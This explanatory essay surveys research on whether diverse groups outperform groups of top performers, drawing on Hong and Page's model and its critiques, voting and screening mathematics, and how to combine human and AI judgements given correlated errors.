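Romaniega also changed some of Hong and Page's assumptions and proved the opposite conclusion. The new theorem doesn't use copies, and it compares an ability group with a diversity group. Nobody in the ability group ever makes a solution worse. All its members may know the answer from some solutions, but from any other solution, only one member can make progress. The diversity group is much more varied, because from almost every solution it has members who can move directly to each of the better ones. Its one weakness is that one member moves from one solution to a worse one. When the members of each group take turns at random, the ability group always reaches the best solution eventually, but the diversity group sometimes fails.

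That one mistake has lasting effects only because of a new rule about disagreement, which ends the search if one member changes the solution and the next member changes it back. Suppose the diversity group has reached c and the best solution is d. If one member mistakenly moves from c to b and the next member moves back to c, the group has to stop at c.

Without the stopping rule, the group would continue until somebody moved from c to d. Nobody would ever leave d, so the diversity group would also reach the best solution with probability one. Without the mistake, the stopping rule would do no harm, because every move would be an improvement and no member could reverse another's move. Romaniega's conclusion therefore depends on adding both the stopping rule and the mistake, and the diversity group's greater variety does not by itself hurt the group.

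The theorem also leaves out the size of the loss, which could be tiny, and the time each group takes. If ten members of the ability group are equally likely to have the next turn and only one can improve the solution, each improvement takes ten turns on average. Romaniega does not claim that the theorem describes real groups, and uses it to show how much the conclusion depends on the choice of assumptions. The theorem shows this well, and also draws attention to an unrealistic feature of Hong and Page's model, in which members never disagree.

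People who work with an AI system can limit the harm from a bad suggestion by saving the best solution found so far and continuing to search. The suggestion then wastes only time, as long as they can tell which solution is best.

### Problems with more structure

Few real problems are like Hong and Page's ring, where neighbouring points have unrelated values. If a car design is efficient, a slightly lighter version is probably efficient too. Holman and colleagues interpret the random ring as a problem that nobody understands and argue that its best solvers are not experts in any useful sense.

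An expert should be able to repeat a success. In Robert Hodgson's study of wine judging at the California State Fair, judges unknowingly tasted the same wine several times. Only about 10% of the judges in any year put it in the same medal category each time. Those judges were no more likely than others to be consistent the following year, so they had probably been lucky.

Holman and colleagues similarly tested the solvers on the ring by comparing each solver's score on one half of the ring with its score on the other half. On random rings, the first score explained only about 1% of the variation in the second. Grim and colleagues likewise found that the best heuristics changed completely from one random ring to the next.

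Both teams then made the rings smoother. They gave random values to only some points and joined those points with straight lines. The smoothing factor is roughly the average distance between the points with random values. The table shows some of Holman and colleagues' results for groups of nine solvers with step sizes up to 12, working by relay on 100 rings at each smoothing level.

| Smoothing factor | Correlation between scores on the two halves | Better group |
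|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | Random solvers |
| 1 | 0.78 | Random solvers |
| 2 | 0.93 | Random solvers |
| 3 | 0.95 | Random solvers |
| 4 | 0.96 | Best solvers, by very little |
| 10 | 0.94 | Best solvers |
| 20 | 0.93 | Best solvers |

Expertise appears once the problem has a little structure. On smoothed rings, Grim and colleagues found that nearly all the best heuristics included a step of 1, which climbs a slope without missing the top. As smoothing increased, nearly all also included a step of 12, which can cross a valley. But random groups still beat groups of the best solvers at smoothing factors from 1 to 3, where the best solvers are already reliably better as individuals. So diversity can beat real expertise in this model, but only on fairly rough problems.

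Coverage does not explain why the best solvers win on smoother rings. A random group of nine usually has eleven or twelve of the twelve step sizes, so it should get stuck at fewer points than a group of similar experts. If it still scores lower, it must be stopping at worse points. Grim and colleagues suggest that a step of 2 may carry a solver over the top of a hill and onto the slope beyond, and the solver cannot step back because solvers only move clockwise. A group with nearly every step size may therefore take a small improvement and miss a larger one.

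This may also be why tournaments suit diverse groups, since the group compares all its members' stopping points before moving on. Grim and colleagues found that tournaments greatly reduced the best solvers' advantage on smoother rings.

The results also depend on how many methods are available. At a smoothing factor of 8, the best solvers win when step sizes go up to 12, but random groups win again when they go up to 24. Grim and colleagues found that, as a rough rule, random groups do better when the largest step is at least three times the smoothing factor. Group size matters too. In Holman and colleagues' simulations, the best solvers won under most conditions when groups had three members, and larger groups gave random solvers more of an advantage.

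Researchers disagree about how serious these limits are. At a smoothing factor of 6, the groups of best solvers averaged 0.760 and the random groups 0.756, out of a maximum of 1. The random groups' lead on the original rings was more than five times as large as that gap. Wallrich (2022), in *Groups of diverse problem-solvers outperform groups of highest-ability problem-solvers*, replicated the main findings of Hong and Page and of Grim and colleagues, but concluded that the limits were less severe than Grim and colleagues had suggested and that diverse groups still seemed to do better overall in this kind of model.

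### Staircases and strings

Reijula and Kuorikoski added structure in a different way in *The Diversity-Ability Trade-Off in Scientific Problem Solving* (2021). They kept the random ring but placed a staircase of points with steadily rising values on it. The gaps between the stairs follow a pattern, such as 5, 12, 5, 12. A solver with both step sizes can climb from stair to stair, while a solver with only one soon gets stuck, so ability now means having the right methods for this particular problem.

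With a pattern of three step sizes, the best solvers generally beat random ones in tests on 100 rings. Their lead disappeared in groups of more than about ten, because larger random groups had nearly all the step sizes and could again try everything. When Reijula and Kuorikoski varied the pattern, the best solvers had the clearest lead in small groups on problems that needed few step sizes. Random solvers had a slight lead in large groups when the pattern was complicated.

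They also tried a model from an earlier paper by Hong and Page, in which a solution is a list of yes-or-no choices. Twenty choices give more than a million possible solutions. Each solver has three moves, each of which reverses a particular set of choices. When the groups started from random solutions and did not always apply their moves in the same order, neither the best solvers nor the random ones did systematically better. When the group started from the same solution as in the individual tests and always used the same order, the best solvers did much better. When solutions had random values, a high individual score predicted success in a group only if the group's task repeated the conditions of the test. A high score on an AI benchmark may be equally uninformative if the real task starts from a different point than the benchmark.

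Reijula and Kuorikoski used the same model to estimate how often a new member contributes more than the one before. Hong and Page had proved that this can happen, although in economics extra workers normally add less and less. The probability was 23% in groups of three and fell to 12% in groups of eight. A team should therefore expect that each new AI system will usually add less than the last.

Researchers have studied other kinds of models less. Reijula, in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, used a different landscape, in which scientists can learn from each other, and found that cognitive diversity helped only when the problems were difficult enough. Duijf points out that researchers had not systematically studied the trade-off between diversity and expertise in small groups that discuss a yes-or-no question, such as a jury or a doctor with an AI adviser.

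### Experts and a few outsiders

Groups can mix top performers with random members, and Holman and colleagues tested every possible mixture in groups of nine. On the original random rings, groups with six or more random members did about equally well. Below six, performance fell each time a top performer replaced a random member, and the group of nine top performers did worst.

On smoother rings with a relay, groups generally improved as they gained experts, but the best groups had one or two random members. A group with one expert and otherwise random members did at least as well as an entirely random group at every level of smoothness. The maximum-coverage group, which had won on the roughest rings, did worse under most conditions than any group with at least one expert. In tournaments on the smoother rings, nine experts did worse than nine random solvers, and mixed groups did best.

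These results fit the rest of the evidence. On a structured problem, experts know which moves usually work, but they tend to know the same ones. One outsider can help them when they are stuck, as seems to have happened with Erdős problem 1196, where specialists had overlooked one step. But eight outsiders may lead the search away from the best approach.

### Choosing an AI system for a group

None of these simulations included an AI system, and their solvers were much simpler than people or language models. The simulations are therefore more useful for deciding which questions to ask than for estimating how large the benefit of diversity would be.

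A team can start by testing whether its problem has experts, giving the same people and AI systems two sets of similar problems and comparing the rankings. If the best performers on the first set are no better than average on the second, their scores were mostly luck, and the team should choose members who try different things. A drug company looking for a treatment for a poorly understood disease may be in this position. If the same solvers rank highest both times, the team should usually keep them and add one or two who work differently. Stable rankings do not justify a team of only top performers, since random groups still beat such teams at some levels of smoothness where rankings were very stable.

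In fields where AI systems are now the most reliable solvers, they take the place of the experts rather than the outsider. A team that uses several copies of the best system is then like a group of top performers with nearly identical heuristics. The useful outsider could be a person, even one who would do worse than any of the systems when working alone, or a weaker AI system whose developers trained it differently, but neither would help merely by being different or less able.

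How much a team gains from variety also depends on how it organises its search. AI systems make tournaments easy to run, because many can work from the same starting point at once. The simulations suggest that tournaments favour variety, especially when the systems have many methods to choose from. But each round of a tournament ends with the group choosing the best result, and in all these simulations it chose without error.

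## What happens when the group cannot tell which proposal is best?

Hong and Page's theorem and related results assume that group members evaluate solutions the same way. *The Power of Diversity over Large Solution Spaces* (LiCalzi and Surucu, 2012) proves that two randomly chosen solvers, neither of whom can always succeed alone, become almost certain to find the best solution together as the number of possible solutions grows. Their chance is 37.5% with three possible solutions and about 48% with five. But the proof assumes that solvers correctly compare every solution they examine, and that whoever finds the best one can show its value to the others.

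### One wrong ranking

In the four-state example, value rises in equal steps from 1/4 at a to 1 at d. Solver 1 moves from a to b and from c to d, and solver 2 moves from b to c, so together they always reach d. Now suppose a reviewer has to approve each move but ranks one pair of neighbouring solutions in the wrong order.

| Reviewer | From a | From b | From c | From d | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
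| Ranks everything correctly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ranks c above d | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1 | 0.8125 |
| Ranks b above c | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

A reviewer who ranks c above d rejects solver 1's last move, and the pair's average falls from 1 to 0.8125. Solvers 2 and 3 reach the same score with a perfect reviewer, so the mistake cancels solver 1's advantage over solver 3. A reviewer who ranks b above c lowers the average further, to 0.75, because the group never gets from b to c and so cannot continue to d. Solver 1 could have reached 0.75 alone, so the group gains nothing from having solver 2, even though solver 2's proposals are as useful as before.

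The group can fix one of these mistakes by keeping the solutions the reviewer rejects. LiCalzi and Surucu's solvers pass on every solution they have examined, including the inferior ones. If solvers 1 and 2 did this, solver 1 could continue from c even though the reviewer ranked it below b. The reviewer would then correctly choose d, and the average would return to 1. But the reviewer who ranks c above d would still choose c at the end.

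### Misunderstood proposals

A group can agree on every ranking and still fail because its members misunderstand each other. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* (Hankins, Muldoon and Schaefer, 2023) adds misunderstandings to the ring of 2,000 points. Group members all agree how good a point is after visiting it, but they misreport the location of the best point they found. The groups had nine members with step sizes up to 20, and the rings had smoothing factors from 4 to 16.

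In one version, the error is half the total difference between two solvers' step sizes. Suppose a solver with the heuristic (1, 2, 3) finds a peak at point 2 and passes it to a solver with the heuristic (10, 1, 7). Their step sizes differ by 9, 1 and 4, a total of 14, so the error is 7 and the second solver starts from point 9 instead of point 2.

This kind of error significantly harmed random groups, whose members differ more from one another than the best solvers do. In relays, random groups did worse than groups of the best solvers at every level of smoothness, because each handover added a new error to the earlier ones. The harm was smaller in tournaments because the group reports only one location per round.

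Random errors had less predictable effects. In some relays they improved the random groups' results relative to those of the best solvers, and Hankins and colleagues found no obvious reason for this. The researchers also argue that errors can help groups of experts by moving them away from a point where all of them are stuck. Some of these results are hard to apply to real groups. In the version where the reported location follows an exponential distribution, the typical error is as large as the number of the point itself. A solver would report point 2 almost correctly but could send the group nearly anywhere from point 1,500, even though the ring's points are numbered arbitrarily.

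An AI system that provides a complete program or proof avoids some of this trouble, because the next person starts from exactly what the system found. But that person still has to understand it well enough to continue, and for Erdős problem 1196 that required an expert.

### Groups that vote

People who fail to find an answer may also fail to recognise it. *The more the merrier?* measured this with two kinds of puzzle. In one, people had to find a closed route that visits every point in a network once, and they could check a route by following it. In the other, they had to choose a winning move in a two-player game, and checking a move meant thinking through the opponent's possible replies. The hard versions were about equally difficult, and fewer than one in five people solved either. Everyone then judged a correct solution, a wrong solution and their own.

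Of the people who had failed to solve the route puzzle, 88% accepted the correct solution and 6% accepted the wrong one. In the game, only 36% accepted the correct move, while 55% accepted the wrong one.

The researchers used these rates to simulate groups in which a majority had to accept the correct solution and reject the wrong one. On the route puzzle, larger groups always did better. In the game, success peaked at 12 members and then fell. A group of 12 already has about a 90% chance of including someone who has found the winning move, and adding members mainly raises the chance that the majority rejects it. If 18% of people solve a problem and always recognise the answer, about 39% of the others must also recognise it for larger groups to keep improving. In the game, only 36% did. The researchers suggest that one group could produce solutions and a separate group of experts could choose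 among them.

Keuschnigg and Ganser (2017), in *Crowd Wisdom Relies on Agents' Ability in Small Groups with a Voting Aggregation Rule*, simulated groups that only combine their members' judgements. Large groups of varied members did better than equally large groups of similar but more able members. In groups of fewer than about 16, variety was most important when members estimated a quantity and took the average. When they voted on a set of options, variety was much less important and individual ability remained crucial.

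One reason for the difference is that errors in estimates can cancel out even between two people. If one guess is 10 too high and another is 6 too low, the average is only 2 too high. Two votes for different diagnoses can't be averaged into a third diagnosis that is closer to the truth. Duijf's *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems* also separates estimating and voting from search problems like Hong and Page's, in which the group looks for the best of thousands of options. Most teams of people and AI systems have far fewer than 16 members. If they search for solutions that anyone can check, a weaker member that reasons differently may be valuable. If they vote on a diagnosis, they should usually choose the most accurate members.

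Members who all listen to the same source lose much of the benefit of voting. Karge (2025), in *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability*, calculated how much extra ability is needed to make up for this. Each voter either uses their own judgement or, with probability π, copies an opinion leader. A voter's ability, Δp, is how much more likely they are to support the correct option than any wrong one when they judge for themselves. Suppose one group has more ability, by an amount λ, while members of the other group copy the leader less often, by an amount ε. By Karge's condition, the more independent group has the better guaranteed minimum accuracy if

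ε ≥ λ(1 − π)/(Δp + 1),

where π is the rate of copying in the abler group and Δp is the ability of the more independent one. If Δp is 0.4 and π is 0.2, then members who copy the leader 14% of the time instead of 20% make up for a difference in ability of 0.1.

If all members of a committee ask the same AI system before voting, that system is an opinion leader in this sense. In Karge's model, adding voters guarantees a correct result in the long run only if π is below Δp/(Δp + 1), which is about 29% in this example. Above that rate, a mistaken leader may mislead a group of any size.

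### Different standards

Members may also rank proposals differently because they have different aims. Michelini and Osorio (2025), in *Can Scientific Communities Benefit from a Diversity of Standards?*, call this evaluative diversity. In one of their examples, the chemist Justus von Liebig proposed a model of photosynthesis in 1843 to improve crop production, and Adolf Baeyer proposed another in 1870 to explain the role of formaldehyde. Scientists regarded both as valuable until the 1920s, and people with other aims adapted parts of existing models for their own.

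Michelini and Osorio simulated communities of 30 scientists. Each approach is a list of ten yes-or-no choices, and the value of each choice depends on five of the others. At each step, a scientist changes one choice and keeps the change if they judge it an improvement. They then look at what colleagues have shared and switch to the best of it if they think it is better than their current approach. A diversity coefficient between 0 and 1 sets how often scientists may disagree about the value of part of an approach. The community's success is its members' average satisfaction with their final approaches, each judged by their own standards.

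Communities with diverse standards did best when everyone communicated with everyone else and shared the approach they had just tried, even if they had rejected it. Michelini and Osorio call the benefit "proxy serendipity", meaning that one scientist finds something useless to them that another scientist needs. Under these conditions, a diversity coefficient of about 0.3 was enough for diverse communities to outperform single-standard communities, even when the single-standard communities used the sparser communication that suited them best. Single-standard communities were ahead for the first 30 to 40 steps, however. The advantage of diversity also depended on the number of different views, since at a coefficient of 0.3 the single-standard communities still won if there were only two views on each disputed point.

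When Michelini and Osorio instead picked one scientist's standards at random and treated them as the only correct ones, diverse communities never did better than communities with a single standard, and they did worse as diversity increased. Different standards can therefore help people who want different things. For example, a chemist looking for a battery material may reject a compound that a colleague needs for a heat-resistant coating. But if both need a material for the same battery and one of them misjudges the compound, their disagreement has no such benefit.

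The simulated scientists also judge every approach they hear about instantly and without error. If 30 people each share two approaches with all the others, the community makes 1,740 judgements at every step. In real research, each judgement takes time and some are wrong, so the drawbacks of sharing everything may outweigh the benefits.

### Screening unfamiliar proposals

Suppose an AI system produces 100 unfamiliar proposals, of which five are good. A check that passes 90% of good proposals and 10% of bad ones sounds accurate. It passes 4.5 good proposals on average, but also 9.5 of the 95 bad ones, so only 32% of the accepted proposals are good. The table compares this check with some others, including the judgements of the people who had failed to solve the puzzles in *The more the merrier?*

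| Check | Good proposals accepted | Bad proposals accepted | Share of accepted that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 90% of good, 10% of bad | 4.5 | 9.5 | 32% |
| Passes 100% of good, 10% of bad | 5 | 9.5 | 34% |
| Passes 90% of good, 1% of bad | 4.5 | 0.95 | 83% |
| Two independent checks, each passing 90% of good and 10% of bad | 4.05 | 0.95 | 81% |
| Non-solvers on the route puzzle (88%, 6%) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 44% |
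| Non-solvers on the game (36%, 55%) | 1.8 | 52.25 | 3% |

When good proposals are rare, rejecting bad ones matters much more than catching every good one. A second check that makes different mistakes from the first is nearly as useful as a much stricter check, but one that misses the same flaws adds almost nothing. Using the non-solvers' judgements on the game to filter proposals would leave a smaller share of good ones than no check at all.

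A group also has to pay for checking. Suppose each check costs €100, and each accepted proposal then goes through a €1,000 trial that shows for certain whether it is good. Let p be the share of proposals that are good, s the share of good proposals that pass the check, f the share of bad ones that pass, and W the worth of a good proposal. If C is the cost of a check and T the cost of a trial, an extra source of proposals is worth having when

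psW > C + T[ps + (1 − p)f].

For the original 100 proposals, checks cost €10,000 and trials €14,000, so the 4.5 good proposals cost about €5,300 each. The stricter check reduces this to about €3,400. If only one proposal in 100 is good, each good one costs about €23,100 with the original check and €13,200 with the stricter one. If a computer can do the stricter check for €1 per proposal, the €13,200 falls to about €2,200. A source that is wrong 99% of the time can therefore be worth having if people can check its proposals strictly and cheaply, as they can check formal proofs with a proof checker.

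The share p should count only good proposals that the group would not have found otherwise. Suppose 10% of one system's proposals are good, but nine in ten of those repeat what the group already has. That system supplies one new good proposal per hundred, while a more unusual system with a 5% success rate may supply five. If reviewers have no spare time, they must check fewer proposals from an existing source to check those from a new one, so the new source has to produce more good proposals per check than the one it replaces.

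### The highest-rated proposal

Groups often rate their proposals and choose the highest-rated one. A rating reflects both the proposal's merit and the reviewer's error, and the top-rated proposal out of 100 has usually benefited from both. Its rating therefore tends to be too high, even if the reviewers' errors average zero across all 100.

Unfamiliar proposals can make this worse. Suppose a group receives 100 familiar and 100 unfamiliar proposals. In both sets, merit follows a bell curve with an average of 50 points and a standard deviation of 10. The reviewers' errors have a standard deviation of 5 points for familiar proposals and 10 for unfamiliar ones. The table shows the expected results for the highest-rated proposal in each set.

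| Proposals | Highest rating | True merit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 familiar | 78 | 72 |
| 100 unfamiliar | 85 | 68 |
| 1,000 unfamiliar | 96 | 73 |

The reviewers would tend to choose the unfamiliar proposal, although the familiar one is better on average. Increasing the number of unfamiliar proposals to 1,000 still helps, but about half of the increase in the highest rating comes from error.

The group can correct for this if it knows roughly how reliable its ratings are. In this example, it would count 80% of a familiar proposal's lead over the average and 50% of an unfamiliar one's. It could also ask new reviewers to rate the top few proposals without seeing the first ratings. The new reviewers' errors would be as likely to lower a rating as to raise it, unless they misjudged the proposals for the same reasons as the first reviewers.

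Reviewers will probably judge unfamiliar proposals less accurately than familiar ones when the proposals come from an AI system whose mistakes they have not learned to anticipate. They may also mark down anything strange. Good unfamiliar proposals would then rarely rank at the top, and the group would lose the benefit of a different way of thinking without noticing.

Such errors may also reduce the advantage that tournaments give varied groups, because picking the best of nine results in every round gives overrated solutions more chances to win.

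### When the group's standards are wrong

Sometimes a strange proposal looks bad because the group's standards are wrong. If everybody in the four-state example believed that c was better than d, solver 1 would never propose moving from c to d. The group would keep stopping at c and have no reason to question its ranking. A solver who ranked the two correctly would keep proposing d. Even if the reviewer rejected it every time, the repeated disagreement would give the group a reason to measure both solutions. If the group measured them, its average would rise from 0.8125 to 1.

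Hankins and colleagues also say that a lack of trust in a diverse group can lead its members to hold each other to higher standards, though not always. For the same reason, people may examine an AI system's argument more carefully than a colleague's and find a weakness in an assumption they had always accepted.

But a group cannot reconsider every rejection. In the screening example, the original check rejects 86 proposals, of which an average of 0.5 are good, so reviewers who reopened rejections at random would need to check about 170 to find one mistake. An objection from the proposer helps only if it is more likely when the rejection was wrong. If a system defends all its proposals with equal confidence, its objections don't help reviewers choose which rejections to reopen.

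Objections are most useful when the group can test them without first accepting the objector's standards. For example, anyone could follow the few moves in Thompson's counterexample to Hong and Page's theorem and see that a condition was missing, even if they didn't share Thompson's low opinion of the theorem.

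## When does combining a person's judgement with a machine's make it more accurate?

A doctor usually has to choose a treatment before anyone knows whether the diagnosis was right, and a forecast is only useful before the event. When a person and an AI system disagree in such cases, neither can show that the other is wrong, but combining their answers may still be more accurate than relying on either one. The gain in accuracy depends on how accurate each is and how often they make the same mistakes.

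### Errors that cancel out

Suppose the true value of something is 100, and two people guess 90 and 120. Their average guess is 105, which is closer to the truth than either guess. Hong and Page's diversity prediction theorem describes this effect exactly. If s₁ to sₙ are the guesses, c is their average and θ is the truth, then

(c − θ)² = (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − θ)² − (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − c)².

The crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the spread of the guesses. In the example, the individual squared errors, 100 and 400, average 250. Both guesses are 15 away from the crowd's guess of 105, so the spread is 15² = 225. The crowd's squared error is therefore 250 − 225 = 25, which is the square of its error of 5. The identity also holds when the guesses are probabilities, and Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, point out that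 it extends to other ways of scoring forecasts.

The spread is never negative, so the squared error of the average of the guesses is at most the members' average squared error. The average can still be much worse than the best member's guess. If the true value is 100 and the guesses are 98 and 120, their average is 109, which has a squared error of 81, while the better guess has a squared error of 4.

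Making a group's guesses more varied does not necessarily reduce its error. Romaniega argues that the spread and the average individual error in the identity both depend on the same guesses, so changing one generally changes the other. If the second person guesses 150 instead of 120, the spread quadruples to 900, but the average individual error rises to 1,300 and the crowd's error rises from 25 to 400. Page similarly writes in *The Diversity Bonus* that choosing the most varied group makes even less sense than choosing the most accurate one.

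More spread among guesses makes their average more accurate if the average individual error stays the same, but that is possible only when the errors cancel out better. If the correct answer is 100, guesses of 84 and 116 are individually about as inaccurate as guesses of 90 and 120, but they average 100 instead of 105. To make this change on purpose, the group would have to know that its average was too high, in which case it could simply lower the average.

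### Two judges with known errors

The identity applies to one set of guesses after the truth is known. To decide in advance how to combine two judges, a group needs to know how they tend to err. Suppose both are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero over many cases. Let σ₁² and σ₂² be their error variances, which are their average squared errors. Let ρ be their error correlation, the degree to which they are wrong on the same cases and in the same direction. It runs from −1 to 1, and is 0 if their errors are independent. The best weighted average of their answers has an error variance of

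σ₁²σ₂²(1 − ρ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂),

and the weight on the second judge is (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) divided by the same denominator.

Suppose the person has an error variance of 1 and the machine has one of 4, so the machine's typical error is twice as large as the person's. The table shows what the person gains from the machine.

| Error correlation | Best weight on the machine | Variance with the best weights | Variance with equal weights |
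|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 0.8 | −0.33 | 0.80 | 2.05 |

A machine can improve on a person's judgement even when it is much less accurate than the person. If the person's errors have a variance of 1, the machine's have a variance of 4, and the two are independent, the best weighted average has an error variance of 0.8. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the machine adds nothing. In general, the weaker judge adds nothing when the correlation equals the better judge's typical error divided by the weaker judge's. In this example, an equally weighted average is more accurate than the person alone only if the correlation is below −0.25.

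In the last row, the machine becomes useful again because its errors are very similar to the person's. It exaggerates mistakes that both tend to make, so its answer shows which way the person is probably wrong. If the person estimates 105 and the machine 120, the best combined estimate is 100. This only works if the correlation really is 0.8. If the errors were independent, combining the estimates the same way would give a variance of 2.22, more than twice the person's own.

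In tests on real forecasts, combining human and machine judgement sometimes improved accuracy and sometimes reduced it. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that was less accurate than market prices on one set of questions, but a combination that gave the system about a third of the weight was more accurate than either. On another set, the system alone was more accurate than both the market and the combination. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), a study of predictions about business ventures, the best human judge and the best model combined scored 0.67, lower than the model alone. Simple averages and votes in that study rarely beat the best individual judge, and they often did worse when they included weaker judges.

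### What a person can offer a better machine

The formula is the same for people and machines, so the table also applies with the roles reversed. If the machine's errors have a variance of 1 and the person's have a variance of 4, the person's estimate should get a weight of 0.2 when the errors are independent and 0 when their correlation is 0.5.

As the machine improves, the person's errors must be less correlated with the machine's for a weighted average of their judgements to be more accurate than the machine alone. If the person's typical error is three times the machine's, the correlation must be below 1/3, and averaging reduces the error variance by only 10% even if the errors are independent. If the person's typical error is ten times the machine's, the correlation must be below 0.1, and averaging with independent errors reduces the variance by about 1%, so a person's general second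 opinion adds very little.

A person can still be valuable if they are better than the machine at judging some kinds of case. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) gives an example in which a doctor and an algorithm estimate the severity of a disease on a scale from 0 to 5. The patients fall into two equally common types, and the table shows the average error for each.

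| Patients | Doctor | Algorithm | Doctor using the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The doctor relies mostly on the algorithm for type 1 and mostly on their own judgement for type 2, and the result is more accurate than either alone. This can happen even when both make larger errors on the same type. For example, the combined average is also 0.45 if the doctor's errors are 1.48 on type 1 and 0.02 on type 2, and the algorithm's are 0.53 and 0.47.

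Donahue and colleagues prove that complementarity is impossible in their model if one party is at least as good on every type of case, or if the doctor's weight is the same for every type. Their model assumes that the combined error on each type lies between the two parties' own errors, so errors can never cancel out. In the earlier example they could, which is why a constant weight of 0.2 reduced the variance from 1 to 0.8. A person and a machine can therefore gain either by cancelling each other's errors or by relying on whichever of them is better at the case in question.

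Relying on whichever is better, the person or the machine, can lower the average error while raising it for some cases. In Donahue and colleagues' model, a combination with a lower average error than either alone always does worse than the unaided human on at least one type of case. In this example, the error for type 2 patients rises from 0.35 to 0.46.

### Why confidence is a poor guide

Nobody labels patients as type 1 or type 2, so a doctor working with an AI system might instead use the judgement of whichever is more confident. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) shows that this can fail even if both are calibrated, meaning, for example, that events to which each gives a 90% chance occur 90% of the time.

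The table gives an example with 150 yes-or-no cases. The combined answer is yes if the average of the two probabilities is above 50%. When the two judges disagree, this means following the more confident one.

| Cases | Person's probability | Machine's probability | Actually yes | Person right | Machine right | Combination right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90% | 90% | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
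| 10 | 90% | 40% | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 90% | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 40% | 40% | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 150 | | | 110 | 120 | 120 | 110 |

Each judge is right in 120 cases, but the combination is right in only 110. The person gives 100 cases a 90% chance of being yes, and 90 of them are, so the person's confidence is justified overall. But the ten exceptions are exactly the cases in which the machine disagrees.

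Peng and colleagues prove that other rules have the same weakness. They call a rule reliable if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate judge, for any calibrated judges and any set of cases. This requirement is very weak, but the only rules that meet it are those that always follow the same judge, except when another judge is certain. For any other rule, they construct a set of cases in which the rule is less accurate than every judge.

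The exception for certainty lets one party make the decisions while the other overrules only obvious mistakes, such as a diagnosis based on another patient's scan. It is always safe to follow a calibrated judge who gives a probability of 0% or 100%, because that judge is never wrong. A probability of 95% is not enough, because the 5% of cases where that judge is wrong may be the ones where the other judge disagrees.

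The theorem is about guarantees, so it does not imply that combining judgements usually fails. It also leaves out independence, which allows a majority vote to be more accurate than its members, and records of how the judges did on the same past cases. Either can make a combination work. Someone with such a record for the cases in the table would know that the answer was always no when the judges disagreed. By answering no in those cases, they could get 130 cases right, ten more than either judge.

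### When nobody knows how good the machine is

People often have no such record for a new AI system. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a scientist who asks a language model to predict the results of many possible experiments. The scientist can easily compare the model's predictions with their own, but would have to run the experiments to find out how accurate the model is, which is expensive.

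If the scientist knew how the model's predictions related to the truth, they could benefit from any information in them that their own predictions lacked. Byun and Wilder ask when the scientist can be sure of a gain without knowing this. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Let δ be the lowest covariance that the scientist considers possible between the model's predictions and the truth, and let γ be the highest covariance that they consider possible between the model's errors and their own. The scientist can guarantee a lower average squared error by giving the model some positive weight if and only if

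γ < δ(1 − r²),

where r is the correlation between the scientist's own predictions and the truth. (Byun and Wilder write 1 − r² as a ratio of variances.) If the errors are independent or negatively correlated, γ is zero or less, so it is enough to know that the model has at least some positive relation to the truth. If the errors are positively correlated, the model has to be better or the scientist has to be worse. When δ is 1, a scientist whose predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the truth can accept a γ of up to 0.75, but one with a correlation of 0.9 can accept only 0.19.

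Under Byun and Wilder's other assumptions, this condition simplifies to the scientist being sure that the model's predictions have a higher covariance with the truth than with the scientist's own predictions. The scientist can't tell from frequent agreement with the model whether they are both right or both wrong.

Byun and Wilder found that people's errors were positively correlated with those of GPT-5 models. The correlation was 0.22 for predictions of the results of 43 social science survey experiments and 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions.

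The ForecastBench figure does not show that people and models reason almost identically. Suppose two forecasters predict fair coin tosses, and each independently says 40% or 60% at random. Their errors have a correlation of 0.96, because the outcome of the same toss accounts for most of each forecaster's error. Averaging their forecasts reduces the total squared error by only 2%, but it removes half of the error that better forecasting could remove. The human forecasts in the comparison also had an average squared error of 0.51, while always answering 50% gives 0.25 on the usual scale, so the comparison is a poor guide to how similar people and models are in general.

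Byun and Wilder also tried to make the models' errors more useful by changing the prompts, for example by asking the model to correct likely human mistakes. Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task, asking for contrarian reasoning about the survey experiments, produced a negative correlation (−0.34, down from 0.22). The model's own predictions became less accurate, but combining them with the human predictions now reduced the error by about 6%, compared with 3% before.

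### How similar are different models' errors?

A person could also combine answers from several AI systems, but models share many of their errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, each with three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Some agreement above chance is expected, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. But the more accurate two models were, the more often their errors matched, even if they came from different companies and had different designs.

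Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction is necessary because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. Their measure is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

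κ is 0 if two models agree only as often as independent models with the same accuracies would. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Among models of similar accuracy from different developers, κ rose with accuracy, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of this rise.

More recent models also share errors. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average error correlation between pairs of models was 0.46 on a mixture of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one.

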